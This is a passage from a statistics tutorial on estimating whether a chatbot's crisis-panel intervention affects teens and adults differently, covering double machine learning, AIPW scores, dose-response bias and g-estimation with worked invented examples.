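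When A is either 0 or 1, we can always write the mean outcome as g(X) without the intervention and g(X) + τ(X) with it, even for yes/no outcomes. The model's only restriction is its formula for τ, which here requires high risk to change the effect by the same amount in teens and adults. Adding a term for S·R would remove that restriction.

The table shows the average residuals in the invented example, using the true m and e.

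| Invented group | V, with panel | Mean outcome residual, with panel (points) | V, without panel | Mean outcome residual, without panel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, low-risk | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adults, high-risk | 0.5 | −5.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Teens, low-risk | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Teens, high-risk | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 9.0 |

In every row, dividing the outcome residual by V gives the group's true effect. Least squares combines the rows by solving three equations, one per column. The average of V² within a group is e(X)(1 − e(X)), or 0.09, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 from top to bottom. Since the groups are equally large, we can add these numbers over the groups that each coefficient applies to. With effects in points, the equations are

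0.68β0 + 0.34β1 + 0.34β2 = −4.08

0.34β0 + 0.34β1 + 0.09β2 = −1.40

0.34β0 + 0.09β1 + 0.34β2 = −3.40

and the solution is β0 = −2, β1 = 0 and β2 = −8. The regression has recovered the effects built into the example, with β2 as the extra benefit for high-risk accounts.

The coefficient β1 compares teens and adults of equal risk. Averaging the fitted τ(X) over each population gives −2 − 8 × 0.5 = −6 points for both, which is also correct. These results depend on including risk in the effect formula. If risk appears only in m(X) and e(X), β1 is no longer zero.

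### Effects of any shape

An analyst may not know which characteristics change the effect. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, turned Robinson's equation into a general method for learning τ, which they called the R-learner. It looks for the function τ that minimises the average of

[(Y − m̂(X)) − (A − ê(X))·τ(X)]²

plus a penalty for complexity, where the hats mark estimates. The search can use almost any machine-learning method that minimises a loss. If τ has to follow the linear formula above and there is no penalty, the result is the regression we already have.

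Minimizing this loss recovers the effect. If m and e are known and τ* is the true effect function, the average loss is E[V²(τ(X) − τ*(X))²] plus a constant, so it is smallest when τ equals τ*. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) writes the same loss as a regression that predicts each account's outcome residual divided by its intervention residual, weighted by V². In the invented example, groups with a propensity score of 0.5 get almost three times the weight of groups at 0.1 or 0.9. If τ is too simple to fit every group, it will fit groups with scores near 0.5 best.

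A more obvious approach is to train one model on accounts with the panel and another on accounts without it, then subtract their predictions. Nie and Wager warn that this can make the effect appear to vary when it doesn't, especially if one group is much larger than the other. Each model smooths the data to predict outcomes well, and the distortions from smoothing may not cancel in the subtraction. This is a particular risk when comparing populations. In the invented data, only 30% of adults got the panel, compared with 70% of teens, so the model trained on recipients would smooth adults more heavily, and the model trained on non-recipients would smooth teens more heavily.

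Nie and Wager tested their method on a large study of phone calls urging people to vote. The calls had no detectable effect on turnout, so the researchers could add a known effect, which depended on age and past voting, and check whether the method found it. With 100,000 voters for training, they got the best predictions of turnout and of who was called from boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. For τ, the lasso, a simple linear method, had typical errors of about 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for boosting. A method that used flexible models throughout had typical errors of about 6.4 points. This supports using flexible models for m and e and a simple one for τ, at least when effects are hard to detect. But the added effects had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, compared with 4 in the panel example, where an error of 2.2 points would hide much more of the pattern.

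Nie and Wager chose between the two versions of τ by comparing their losses on held-out data, which were 0.1816 for the lasso and 0.1818 for boosting. The gap is small relative to the losses because nearly all of each loss is noise in people's behaviour, which no effect model can remove. This noise is the same for both versions, so even a small gap can be informative if it persists in fresh data, as it did here.

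Causal forests estimate the effect more locally, using trees that each split the accounts into groups in which the effect seems roughly constant. To estimate the effect for a given kind of account, the forest weights each account in the data by how often it lands in the same group as that kind, then runs Robinson's regression with those weights. This can help find modifiers that nobody thought of, such as device type when a panel works only on phones. A linear formula is enough for checking whether the effect differs between teens and adults, because one coefficient measures the difference.

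### Why an estimate of g cannot simply be plugged in

Machine learning can estimate a complicated g, but subtracting that estimate from the outcome and comparing what remains gives a biased estimate of the intervention's effect. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. Machine-learning methods rely on regularisation, which deliberately smooths or shrinks their predictions to avoid fitting noise. Their errors therefore tend to point in the same direction for similar accounts, and averaging over more accounts doesn't cancel them.

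For a yes/no intervention, regressing Y − ĝ(X) on A in this way gives the average of Y − ĝ(X) among recipients. Suppose the learner in the invented example pulls its predictions toward the middle, so that ĝ is 12% for low-risk accounts and 38% for high-risk ones, when the true rates are 10% and 40%. Most recipients are high-risk, so the prediction is too low for most of them. The estimated effect is then −7.3 points instead of −8.7 among adult recipients, and −6.6 instead of −7.1 among teen recipients. The error is larger for adults because more of the adult recipients are high-risk. As a result, the estimated difference between the populations shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.7.

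Robinson's regression is much less sensitive to this mistake. If e is correct but m̂ is 2 points too high for low-risk accounts and 2 points too low for high-risk ones, the estimate is still right on average. V averages zero within each group, so adding a constant to that group's outcome residuals doesn't change the slope.

This property is called Neyman orthogonality. An estimating equation is orthogonal if small errors in the nuisance functions change its average only through their squares and products. Robinson's equation sets the average of

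(A − e(X))·[Y − m(X) − θ(A − e(X))]

to zero. A small error in m multiplies V, which averages zero for every X. A small error in e multiplies ε or θV, which also average zero. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) compares estimating equations for this model and confirms that the residual-on-residual version is orthogonal.

Chernozhukov and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation. They estimated the nuisance functions with random forests, which average many decision trees, and chose a true g that should have been easy to learn because it was smooth and depended on only a few variables. The distribution of the plug-in estimates still lay well to one side of the true effect. The orthogonal equation, applied to the same simulated data, gave estimates centred on the true effect.

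### Why each account needs predictions from other accounts

Orthogonality doesn't protect against overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its training data. Suppose m̂ reproduces 20% of each training account's deviation from the average outcome. Every outcome residual is then 20% too small, and a true effect of −10 points becomes −8. If ê instead memorises 20% of the variation in which accounts got the panel, the intervention residuals are 20% too small and the estimate becomes −12.5. A model that memorises more in the smaller of two populations could make the effects in the two populations seem to differ.

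Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the data into parts called folds, estimates m and e on all folds but one, and uses the results to predict for the fold left out. Repeating this for each fold gives every account predictions from models fitted without it, and no data are discarded. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed an example in which the outcome model is nearly perfect, but its predictions include a tiny part of each account's own outcome. Without splitting, this biased the estimate of θ by more than its sampling error, and two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias.

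In *DoubleML*, Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with ordinary random forests in 1,000 simulated datasets. Even with the orthogonal equation, using every observation both to train the forests and to estimate the effect clearly biased the estimates, and cross-fitting removed this bias.

### How much bias can remain

For a constant effect, we can calculate the remaining bias in a large sample. Let Δe = ê(X) − e(X) and Δm = m̂(X) − m(X) be the errors in the two nuisance functions. The estimated intervention residual is V − Δe, and the estimated outcome residual is θV + ε − Δm. Their product averages θE[V²] + E[Δe·Δm], because all the other terms average zero. The square of the intervention residual averages E[V²] + E[Δe²]. Dividing the average product by the average square and subtracting θ gives

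bias = (E[Δe·Δm] − θE[Δe²]) / (E[V²] + E[Δe²]).

In the invented example, E[V²] is 0.17 and the average effect is −0.06. Suppose both nuisance functions have a root-mean-square error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Then E[Δe²] is 0.0025, and E[Δe·Δm] can't exceed 0.0025. The bias is at most (0.0025 + 0.06 × 0.0025) / (0.17 + 0.0025), which is about 0.015, or 1.5 points. That is a quarter of the average effect and about three times the standard error with 40,000 accounts. If both errors were half as large, the bias would be at most 0.4 points.

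The 1.5-point bias is a worst case that requires the two models to be wrong about the same accounts in the same proportions. If their errors are unrelated, only the θE[Δe²] term remains and the bias is less than 0.1 points. But the errors could easily be related. For example, if neither model recognises a slang term for self-harm, then for people who use it, ê will underestimate how often the panel appears and m̂ will underestimate how often they send another flagged message. The product of these errors is positive, which makes the panel seem to help less than it does.

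The bias from nuisance errors may also be larger in one language than in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst fits the model separately for English and Portuguese speakers, and that both groups have the same E[V²] and θ as above. The nuisance errors are 0.03 for English and 0.08 for Portuguese. The bias could then reach 0.6 points for English speakers and 3.8 for Portuguese speakers, so an effect that is the same in both languages could appear to differ by more than 3 points.

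The formula also shows why more effort should go into the propensity score than into the outcome model. The bias is zero when ê is exactly right, even if m̂ is poor, but when ê is wrong, the θE[Δe²] term pulls the estimate toward zero even if m̂ is exactly right. A company that randomly withholds the panel from a known share of accounts has the correct e(X) by design.

### How accurate the nuisance estimates must be

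The usual condition is that both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of accounts n grows. Their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling error falls, so the bias eventually becomes negligible relative to sampling error. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* gives a version that allows the outcome model to improve more slowly if the propensity model improves correspondingly faster, but not the reverse. Under a similar condition, Nie and Wager proved that one form of the R-learner, based on penalised kernel regression, does about as well as it would with the exact m and e. How fast its error shrinks then depends on how complicated τ is, even if m and e are much more complicated.

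These conditions describe what happens as a log grows, so a team can't use them as a threshold for the log it has. For 40,000 accounts, n^(−1/4) is about 0.07. The nuisance errors in the example are 0.05, which is below this, but the bias can still be three times the standard error.

The output may not reveal the problem either. In *Perturbed Double Machine Learning*, Zheng, Bonvini and Guo (2026) simulated 1,000 observations with 500 covariates. As they raised the number of covariates that mattered from 5 to 100, the bias grew quickly but the estimated standard errors stayed accurate. The confidence intervals therefore looked as good as before but missed the true effect increasingly often. Zheng and colleagues propose refitting the nuisance models many times with added random noise, dropping the fits whose effect estimates are too far from the original, and combining the intervals from the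 rest. The combined interval is wider, but in their simulations it contained the true effect often enough in cases where the standard one did not. They give a full proof for lasso models but only an informal argument for machine learning in general.

More data can make a confidence interval less reliable. Xu, Ma and Xiang (2026), in *Analytical and Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Double Machine Learning*, measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect with different learners, the machine-learning methods used to estimate the nuisance functions. When the true relationships were linear, coverage with random forests fell from 79% with 1,000 observations to 59% with 3,000, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank. Ordinary linear regression had coverage of 93% and 95% on the same data. When the relationships were nonlinear, its coverage fell to 3% at the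 smaller sample size and zero at the larger, while random forests did well. In a setting with sixty covariates, the random forest intervals never contained the true effect at either sample size.

No learner did well in every setting that Xu and colleagues simulated. But in the setting closest to the panel, which had a yes/no treatment, nonlinear relationships and a modest effect, the three flexible learners all had success rates between 93% and 99%. Those simulations had only ten covariates, though, and conversation text has far more dimensions.

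A result from September 2026 concerns the best that any method could do. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, split each learner's error into two parts. Approximation error, a, is what would remain with unlimited data because the learner can't represent the true function. Stochastic error, s, comes from having a limited sample. With subscripts Y for the outcome learner and A for the intervention learner, the standard guarantee for θ has an error of order

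n^(−1/2) + (a_Y + s_Y)(a_A + s_A).

Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that, in the worst case, the smallest error that any method can achieve is of order

n^(−1/2) + a_Y·a_A + min{a_A·s_Y + s_A², a_Y·s_A + s_Y²}.

The new expression can be much smaller than the standard guarantee. If both learners can represent the truth, both a's are zero. With s_A = 0.02 and s_Y = 0.10, the standard guarantee then contains the product 0.002, while the new expression contains only 0.0004. A simple and accurate model of what triggers the panel can thus make up for a noisy outcome model. But the term a_Y·a_A appears in both expressions. If both learners cannot represent the same feature of a conversation, no method can remove the resulting error without further knowledge of the functions.

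Hu and Simchi-Levi conclude that analysts should choose the two learners together, because the pair that predicts best separately need not give the best estimate of θ. This advice is hard to apply directly because nobody knows the four error sizes in a real log and the result leaves out constant factors. Getting the smaller error also requires a special estimator that Yihong Gu published in 2026, rather than the standard regression. The proof covers a single constant effect and assumes evenly spread covariates, so it doesn't yet establish how well anyone can estimate a difference between populations.

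### The procedure

An analyst can fit the model in six steps.

1. Divide the users at random into five folds, and keep everything from one user in the same fold, including second accounts if the log can link them. Otherwise a model may train on someone's Monday and then predict the same person's Tuesday, which brings overfitting back. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds usually worked better than two.

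2. Choose several learners for m and e, including at least one simple linear model and one flexible model such as boosting. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) recommends stacking, which combines the learners' predictions using weights based on how well each predicts new data. This avoids staking the result on one learner, which Xu and colleagues' simulations show to be risky.

3. Tune each learner using only the training folds, and compare prediction errors separately for each population. The average of (A − ê(X))² on new accounts equals E[V²] + E[Δe²]. We can't tell from this total how much is error, but E[V²] is the same for every learner, so the learner with the smaller total has the smaller E[Δe²]. The same reasoning applies to m̂.

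4. For each fold, train the models on the other four, predict m and e for the accounts left out, and save the two residuals for each account.

5. Pool the residuals from all the folds. Regress the outcome residual on the intervention residual and on its product with each modifier, using the modifiers that the team chose in advance. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally prefer one pooled estimate to averaging a separate estimate from each fold, because it is more stable.

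6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with new random folds and report the median of each coefficient. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) does this 100 times in its examples and includes the spread between splits in the standard error. If the difference between teens and adults changes sign from one split to another, the log has too little information to settle it.

For a constant effect, the DoubleML package does all of this in R or Python, and its R version accepts custom folds, so an analyst can keep each user's records in the same fold. EconML, a Python package from Microsoft Research, handles effects that vary, and the R package grf fits causal forests. Since the final step is ordinary least squares, an analyst can also run it on the saved residuals in any statistics program.

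## Why populations can seem to differ when they do not

The residual regression gave the right answer in the invented example because its effect formula included risk as well as population. A team comparing only teens with adults might reasonably leave risk out of that formula, since m(X) and e(X) already adjust for it. The panel would then appear to work almost twice as well for adults as for teens, even though the true average effects are identical, the log records every confounder, and both nuisance functions are exactly right.

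### What the coefficient averages

For a yes/no intervention, the outcome residual equals τ(X)V + ε whatever shape τ has, where V = A − e(X). Multiply it by V and average over accounts with the same X. The error term drops out and V² averages e(X)(1 − e(X)), which leaves

E[V(Y − m(X)) | X] = e(X)(1 − e(X))·τ(X).

If the effect formula contains only the population, least squares fits one slope for each population. That slope is the average of V(Y − m(X)) divided by the average of V², so for population s it is

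E[e(X)(1 − e(X))·τ(X) | S = s] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X)) | S = s].

This is a weighted average of effects, with the most weight on accounts whose assignment was hardest to predict. In the invented example, the weights are again 0.25 at a propensity score of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. The economist Joshua Angrist published this result for ordinary regression in 1998, in a study of voluntary military service and the labour market.

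*Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Lal and Chou, 2025) expresses the difference between the coefficient and the average effect as the covariance between weight and effect, with the weights rescaled to average 1. An omitted modifier therefore biases the estimate only if, within a population, it is related to how predictable the assignment was. If the panel works better on phones but phone users are no more or less likely to get it, the formula can safely omit device type.

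Risk can't stay out, because it changes both the effect and the chance of getting the panel. With only the population in the effect formula, the coefficients in the invented example are

adults: (0.09 × −2 + 0.25 × −10) / 0.34 = −7.9 points

teens: (0.25 × −2 + 0.09 × −10) / 0.34 = −4.1 points.

The true effect is −6.0 in both populations. With 40,000 accounts, the false gap of 3.8 points is almost four standard errors from zero, so a significance test would not detect the error.

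The gap comes from the assignment rates alone. The company showed the panel to half of the high-risk adults and half of the low-risk teens, the groups in which assignment was least predictable. Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, suggest asking how large a subpopulation such a coefficient could describe. Here, the adult coefficient is the average effect among all the high-risk adults and a random 36% of the low-risk ones. The teen coefficient is the average effect among all the low-risk teens and a random 36% of the high-risk ones. Although each subpopulation covers 68% of its population, the analyst is comparing mostly high-risk adults with mostly low-risk teens. If the company switched to the adult assignment rates for teens, the teen coefficient would move from −4.1 to −7.9 without any change in the panel or the teens.

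A pooled regression with one constant effect gives −6.0, the correct average, but only because the two errors happen to cancel. With half as many teens, it would give −6.6, although the true average would still be −6.0.

### Smaller groups get larger weights

*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) showed another consequence of the same weighting. Under certain conditions, an ordinary regression coefficient is a weighted average of the average effects among treated and untreated units, and the smaller group gets the larger weight. In the invented example, 30% of adults got the panel, and the average effect among those recipients has 79% of the weight in the adult coefficient. Among teens, 70% got it, and the average effect among recipients has 21% of the weight. If a company shows the panel to most of one population and few of the other, comparing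 the two coefficients therefore roughly compares the effect on non-recipients in the first with the effect on recipients in the second.

A regression coefficient can have the opposite sign from the average effect. Słoczyński found this when reanalysing a well-known dataset on an American job-training programme, in which only 1.1% of people had received the training. The regression coefficient was a gain of $794 in yearly earnings. Estimated separately for the two groups, the effect was a gain of $796 for the trainees and a loss of $4,996 for everyone else, who were mostly much better off to begin with. The average effect was therefore a loss of $4,930.

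*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found the same pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings, with remote jobs as the "treated" group. If 13% of postings are remote, 81% of the weight falls on the effect for remote jobs.

A classifier can also distort the comparison when it supplies the treatment variable, as it did in Farahat's data. The language model rarely labelled an office job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote job postings, and those it missed were better paid. The estimated pay gap was 0.086 on the log scale before correction and 0.14 after. Reading a sample of the postings labelled remote would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all the errors were among the others.

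The effect of refusing may seem to differ between languages because analysts often rely on a classifier to identify refusals, and it may miss more of them in one language than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot refuses in half of the relevant conversations and that refusing lowers a bad outcome by 6 points in both English and Portuguese. If the classifier catches every English refusal but misses a random 40% of the Portuguese ones, the estimated effect is −6.0 points for English and −4.3 for Portuguese. To check for this error, the team would need to read unflagged replies in both languages.

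### Adding the missing modifiers

The most direct fix for an omitted modifier is to add it to the effect formula. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Morzywołek, Decruyenaere and Vansteelandt, 2023) proves that if the formula contains all of X and can match the true τ(X), the weights no longer affect what the regression converges to. Adding risk is enough in the invented example.

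A more flexible learner cannot make up for the missing variable. Morzywołek and colleagues also show that when the effect model includes only some of the covariates, it estimates the weighted average above. A neural network that receives only the population as input will still converge to −7.9 and −4.1.

It is hard to know which modifiers matter and to get the data to estimate how they change the effect. A regression with a separate effect for every county fails if some counties contain only treated or only untreated people, as *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) points out. In a log, the same problem might arise in a severity band where every teen got the panel.

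### Averaging AIPW scores

Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) avoids the need to list the modifiers. It gives each account a score whose average, among accounts with the same X, is τ(X). Let μ1(X) and μ0(X) be the mean outcomes with and without the intervention among accounts with characteristics X. The score is

φ = μ1(X) − μ0(X) + A(Y − μ1(X))/e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − μ0(X))/(1 − e(X)).

The difference μ1(X) − μ0(X) is a predicted effect, and the remaining terms correct it using the account's actual outcome. Dividing by the probability of the treatment the account received weights the correction so that the account also represents similar accounts that received the other treatment.

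Take the high-risk teens, for whom μ1 is 30%, μ0 is 40% and e is 0.9:

| Invented high-risk teen | Further flagged message | No further flagged message | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With panel | +68 points | −43 points | −10 points |
| Without panel | −610 points | +390 points | −10 points |

No individual score is a believable estimate of the effect on one account, but the average score is correct in both rows. Low-risk teens have an average score of −2. Each account counts equally, however predictable its assignment was, so the average for all teens is halfway between −2 and −10, or −6.0. The same calculation gives −6.0 for adults.

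The average is also still correct if one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the outcome model puts μ0 for high-risk teens at 35% instead of 40%. The predicted effect is then −5 points, but outcomes for teens without the panel average 5 points higher than predicted, and the correction subtracts this difference to bring the estimate back to −10. If the propensity model is wrong instead and the outcome model is right, the corrections average zero and the estimate stays at −10.

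An analyst can compare populations by averaging the scores in each one. *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect* (Chernozhukov and Semenova, 2017) shows how to regress the scores on chosen modifiers by ordinary least squares. This gives the best linear approximation to τ(X), with every account weighted equally, and confidence bands. In the example, regressing the scores on population alone gives an intercept of −6 and a coefficient of zero for teens, even though the regression omits risk.

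In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) allows any regression method in place of least squares and calls the result the DR-learner. The method can use cross-fitting, which estimates e and the outcome models on separate parts of the data. Kennedy tested it on simulated data with a jagged outcome function and no treatment effect. Subtracting separately fitted outcome models produced a spurious wavy effect. Regressing the scores instead reduced the squared bias by a factor of about 100.

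### When overlap is poor

The scores of −610 and +390 points are the price of this method. In the original example the price is small. The AIPW difference between teens and adults has a standard error of 1.1 points, the same as for the regression that includes risk, compared with just under 1 point for the regression that leaves it out and gets the wrong answer. But the standard error grows quickly as the company becomes more consistent in showing the panel to high-risk teens:

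| High-risk teens shown the panel (invented) | High-risk teens without it | Regression on population alone: teen coefficient (standard error) | AIPW: teen average (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | −4.1 (0.6) | −6.0 (0.9) |
| 99% | 100 | −2.3 (0.6) | −6.0 (2.5) |
| 99.9% | 10 | −2.0 (0.6) | −6.0 (7.8) |

The table shows the average estimate each method would give across many logs. In the bottom row, a single log could easily give an AIPW estimate of +2 or −14. The regression coefficient stays precise because it gives high-risk teens almost no weight, which also moves it towards −2, the effect on low-risk teens.

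Fisher (2023) shows in *The Connection Between R-Learning and Inverse-Variance Weighting* that if outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the variance of a score is proportional to 1/(e(X)(1 − e(X))). A score at e = 0.99 therefore has about 25 times the variance of one at e = 0.5. Extreme propensities also magnify errors in the models. If the outcome model estimates μ0 for high-risk teens as 35% instead of 40%, and the propensity model estimates e as 0.95 instead of 0.90, the average score becomes −15 instead of −10. Correcting either estimate alone would remove this bias.

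Morzywołek and colleagues had this problem when they studied whether starting dialysis within 24 hours of a kidney injury diagnosis affected deaths among 3,728 intensive-care patients in Ghent. Only 2.9% had started dialysis by then, and the DR-learner's results changed greatly between runs of the analysis.

Fisher's remedy is to weight each score by e(X)(1 − e(X)) before the regression. The weighted version matched or beat the unweighted one in all six simulated settings, with 400 repetitions of each. However, those regressions included all the covariates, so the weights could not change the target. An analyst who weights the scores this way and regresses them on population alone gets −7.9 and −4.1 again. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the residual regression rather than AIPW scores if the effect is known to be constant, which a team asking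 whether the effect varies does not know.

### Interventions given in doses

Some interventions come in doses, so one user may see no crisis panels in a month while another sees six. An analyst can replace A with the number of panels and run the same regression, using the slope to estimate the average effect of one more panel. Lal and Chou show that this estimate can be wrong if each dose has a different effect, even when every user responds in the same way.

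Their proof shows that the coefficient is a weighted average of slopes on the response curve. Each slope is at a point between the user's actual dose and the dose predicted from X, which may be one that nobody can receive, such as 2.6 panels. The regression gives more weight to users whose dose was far from the prediction. These tend to be heavy users, who are on the flat part of the curve if each extra dose has less effect than the last.

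In Lal and Chou's simulation, the outcome rose with the logarithm of the dose plus one. The true average slope was 0.365, but the regression converged to 0.247. With a million observations, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.247 to 0.249.

This can create another false difference between populations. Suppose the first panel in a month helps everyone equally and later panels do nothing. If adults rarely see more than one panel while teens often see several, the estimated slope will be smaller for teens. Comparing the effect of going from no panels to one in each population would show that they respond the same way.

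Lal and Chou's alternative makes such comparisons possible. They divide the doses into bins, use AIPW to estimate for each bin what the mean outcome would be if everyone were in it, and calculate the change from each bin to the next. They then average these changes, giving more weight to the doses that more users receive. With each count as its own bin, their estimate of the average effect of one more dose in the simulated data matched the true value of 0.295.

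They then applied both methods at Netflix, where Chou works, to find out whether using an unnamed feature led people to visit more often. They sampled 12.8 million users, measured how often each used the feature per visit over 28 days, and counted visits in the next 28. The regression estimate was 0.021 standard deviations of visits for each standard deviation of use, while the binned AIPW estimate was 0.788, almost forty times as large. Most users never used the feature, and the estimated gain came entirely from the difference between no use and light use. Beyond light use, more use was associated with fewer visits.

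Netflix's system for causal studies without experiments uses binned AIPW by default. Lal and Chou prefer it because its average represents the company's actual users. The bins also let analysts check whether the weighting made the groups comparable and see which doses produce the effect. Lal and Chou warn that the method can fail when some doses are very rare for some kinds of users, and they recommend using few bins and checking whether the result depends on the choice of bins.

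The Netflix comparison shows how much the choice of average can matter, but it doesn't show that 0.788 is correct, because Lal and Chou had no experiment to check it against. People who try a feature may already be more enthusiastic than people who don't, in ways that the log doesn't record. Going from no use to light use is also a small change in dose, and dividing by it magnifies any such difference.

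### The case for the weighted coefficient

Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, defend the weighted coefficient. In their view, analysts fit a constant effect because they want one number, not because they believe the effect is constant. They argue that analysts should therefore say what that number represents and estimate it without relying on the model being true. For a yes/no intervention, they choose the average effect weighted by e(X)(1 − e(X)).

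They describe it as the result of a trial that recruits people in proportion to their chance of getting the treatment multiplied by their chance of not getting it. Someone with a 10% chance of treatment is roughly ten times as likely to be recruited as someone with a 1% chance, while people with chances between 25% and 75% are recruited at similar rates. Real trials do something similar when they exclude patients whom no doctor would treat, or whom every doctor would. Morzywołek and colleagues add that doctors most need advice about the remaining patients, because some doctors would treat them and others would not.

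Vansteelandt and Dukes also cite a proof that these weights give the average of its kind that can be estimated most precisely. The proof assumes that outcomes are about equally noisy for everyone. Among the invented adults, high-risk accounts have much noisier outcomes, and the plain AIPW average has a smaller standard error than the weighted coefficient (0.66 points compared with 0.74). When overlap is poor, however, the weighted coefficient is far more precise, as the table above shows. Zheng and colleagues chose the weighted coefficient as the target for their perturbed confidence intervals, partly because it remains well defined when the partially linear model is wrong.

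The standard error must also allow for varying effects. In a simulation by Vansteelandt and Dukes with 50 observations, an estimator whose standard error assumed a constant effect produced 95% intervals that contained the weighted average 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.9% for their method. For the residual regression, it is enough to have the software compute "sandwich" standard errors, which don't assume that the model is correct.

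This defence works for a single population. If a company wants to know how much the panel helps adults at risk levels where some accounts get it and others don't, −7.9 is a good answer. But the defence doesn't justify subtracting the teen coefficient from the adult one, because the two imaginary trials have different mixtures of risk. Vansteelandt and Dukes define a separate quantity for effect modification. In the panel example, it is a weighted average of the differences between the teen and adult effects at each risk level, with more weight on levels where both populations include accounts with and without the panel. The difference is zero at both levels, so the average is zero whatever the weights.

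That quantity compares teens and adults of equal risk, which helps a team decide whether teens need a different panel. A team deciding whether to show the panel to everyone needs the average effect over each whole population, as Lal and Chou argue. The two measures can differ even when both are correct. If 80% of teens but only 50% of adults were high-risk, the panel would have the same effect on teens and adults of equal risk, but its average effect would be −8.4 points for teens and −6.0 for adults.

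## Structural mean models, for one intervention and for repeated ones

Partially linear regression begins with an equation for the outcome. A structural mean model has an equation only for the effect, and only among accounts that received the intervention:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1, X] = γ(X; ψ).

Here γ is a formula the analyst chooses, and ψ stands for its unknown coefficients. For the invented panel, the formula could again be ψ0 + ψ1·S + ψ2·R, where S marks teens and R marks high-risk accounts. The model doesn't restrict how often accounts would send another flagged message without the panel, or how that rate depends on age, language or time of day. It also doesn't describe accounts that didn't get the panel, and it allows the panel to affect similar accounts differently.

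James Robins introduced these models in 1994, in a paper on randomised trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. They belong to a family he had been developing since the 1980s for treatments given repeatedly. In *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014) reviewed the whole family and regretted that applied researchers seldom used it, which they attributed largely to a lack of ready-made software.

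### G-estimation, step by step

G-estimation finds ψ by trying to undo the intervention. For a trial value of ψ, the analyst calculates

H(ψ) = Y − Aγ(X; ψ)

for every account. Accounts without the panel keep their recorded outcome, and accounts with it have the trial effect subtracted. If ψ is right, the average of H among recipients with characteristics X is the average outcome they would have had without the panel. If assignment is also as good as random given X, that average is the same as for similar accounts that got no panel. So the analyst looks for the ψ that makes H unrelated to A among accounts with the same X.

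Take the invented high-risk adults, of whom 30% sent a further flagged message with the panel and 40% without it:

| Trial effect, in points | Average H, with panel | Average H, without panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| −5 | 35% | 40% |
| −10 | 40% | 40% |
| −15 | 45% | 40% |

The two averages match at −10, which is the true effect.

With many covariates, too few accounts are identical to compare, but an analyst can check whether H helps predict A in a model that already includes X. Hernán and Robins used this method with data on 1,566 smokers to estimate how much weight people gain because they quit. They calculated 31 versions of H, for effects from 2.0 to 5.0 kg in steps of 0.1, and added each in turn to a logistic regression that predicted who had quit. The coefficient on H was closest to zero at 3.4 and 3.5 kg, and a finer search gave an estimate of 3.446 kg. The 95% confidence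 interval, about 2.5 to 4.5 kg, consists of the trial values at which H did not significantly predict quitting.

G-estimation requires H to match the outcome without the intervention only on average, so it works whether or not everyone responds in the same way. For a yes/no outcome, H can't be each person's own outcome without the intervention. With an effect of −10 points, for example, every recipient of the panel has an H of either 0.10 or 1.10, while the outcome itself can only be 0 or 1.

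It does not correct for missing outcomes. If some users delete their conversations before the seven days end, Hernán and Robins would first weight each remaining account by 1 divided by its probability of remaining, given A and X. This weighting assumes that the recorded characteristics explain which users delete their conversations.

### The estimating equation and its double robustness

When γ is linear in ψ, nobody has to search. The estimate is the solution of

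Σ q(X)·(A − e(X))·(Y − Aγ(X; ψ) − h(X)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all accounts and h(X) = E[Y(0) | X] is the mean outcome without the panel. The function q(X) supplies one equation per coefficient, and for the formula above the natural choice is 1, S and R. Other choices also give consistent estimates, but they may be less precise.

Like AIPW, the equation is doubly robust. If γ has the right form, the estimate is consistent when either e or h is right. If e is right, A − e(X) averages zero for every X. At the true ψ, the last factor has the same average with and without the panel, so the product also averages zero. If h is right, the last factor averages zero at the true ψ, whatever A is.

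The invented high-risk teens have a propensity score of 0.9, and 40% of them would send a further flagged message without the panel. Putting wrong values into the equation gives these estimates:

| Propensity score used | h used | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (right) | 30% (wrong) | −10.0 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 40% (right) | −10.0 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 30% (wrong) | −1.1 |

### The same estimator as partially linear regression

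The mean outcome among all accounts with characteristics X is the mean without the panel plus the effect on the share who got it, or m(X) = h(X) + e(X)γ(X; ψ). If we put m(X) − e(X)γ(X; ψ) in place of h(X), the last factor of the estimating equation becomes

Y − m(X) − (A − e(X))·γ(X; ψ).

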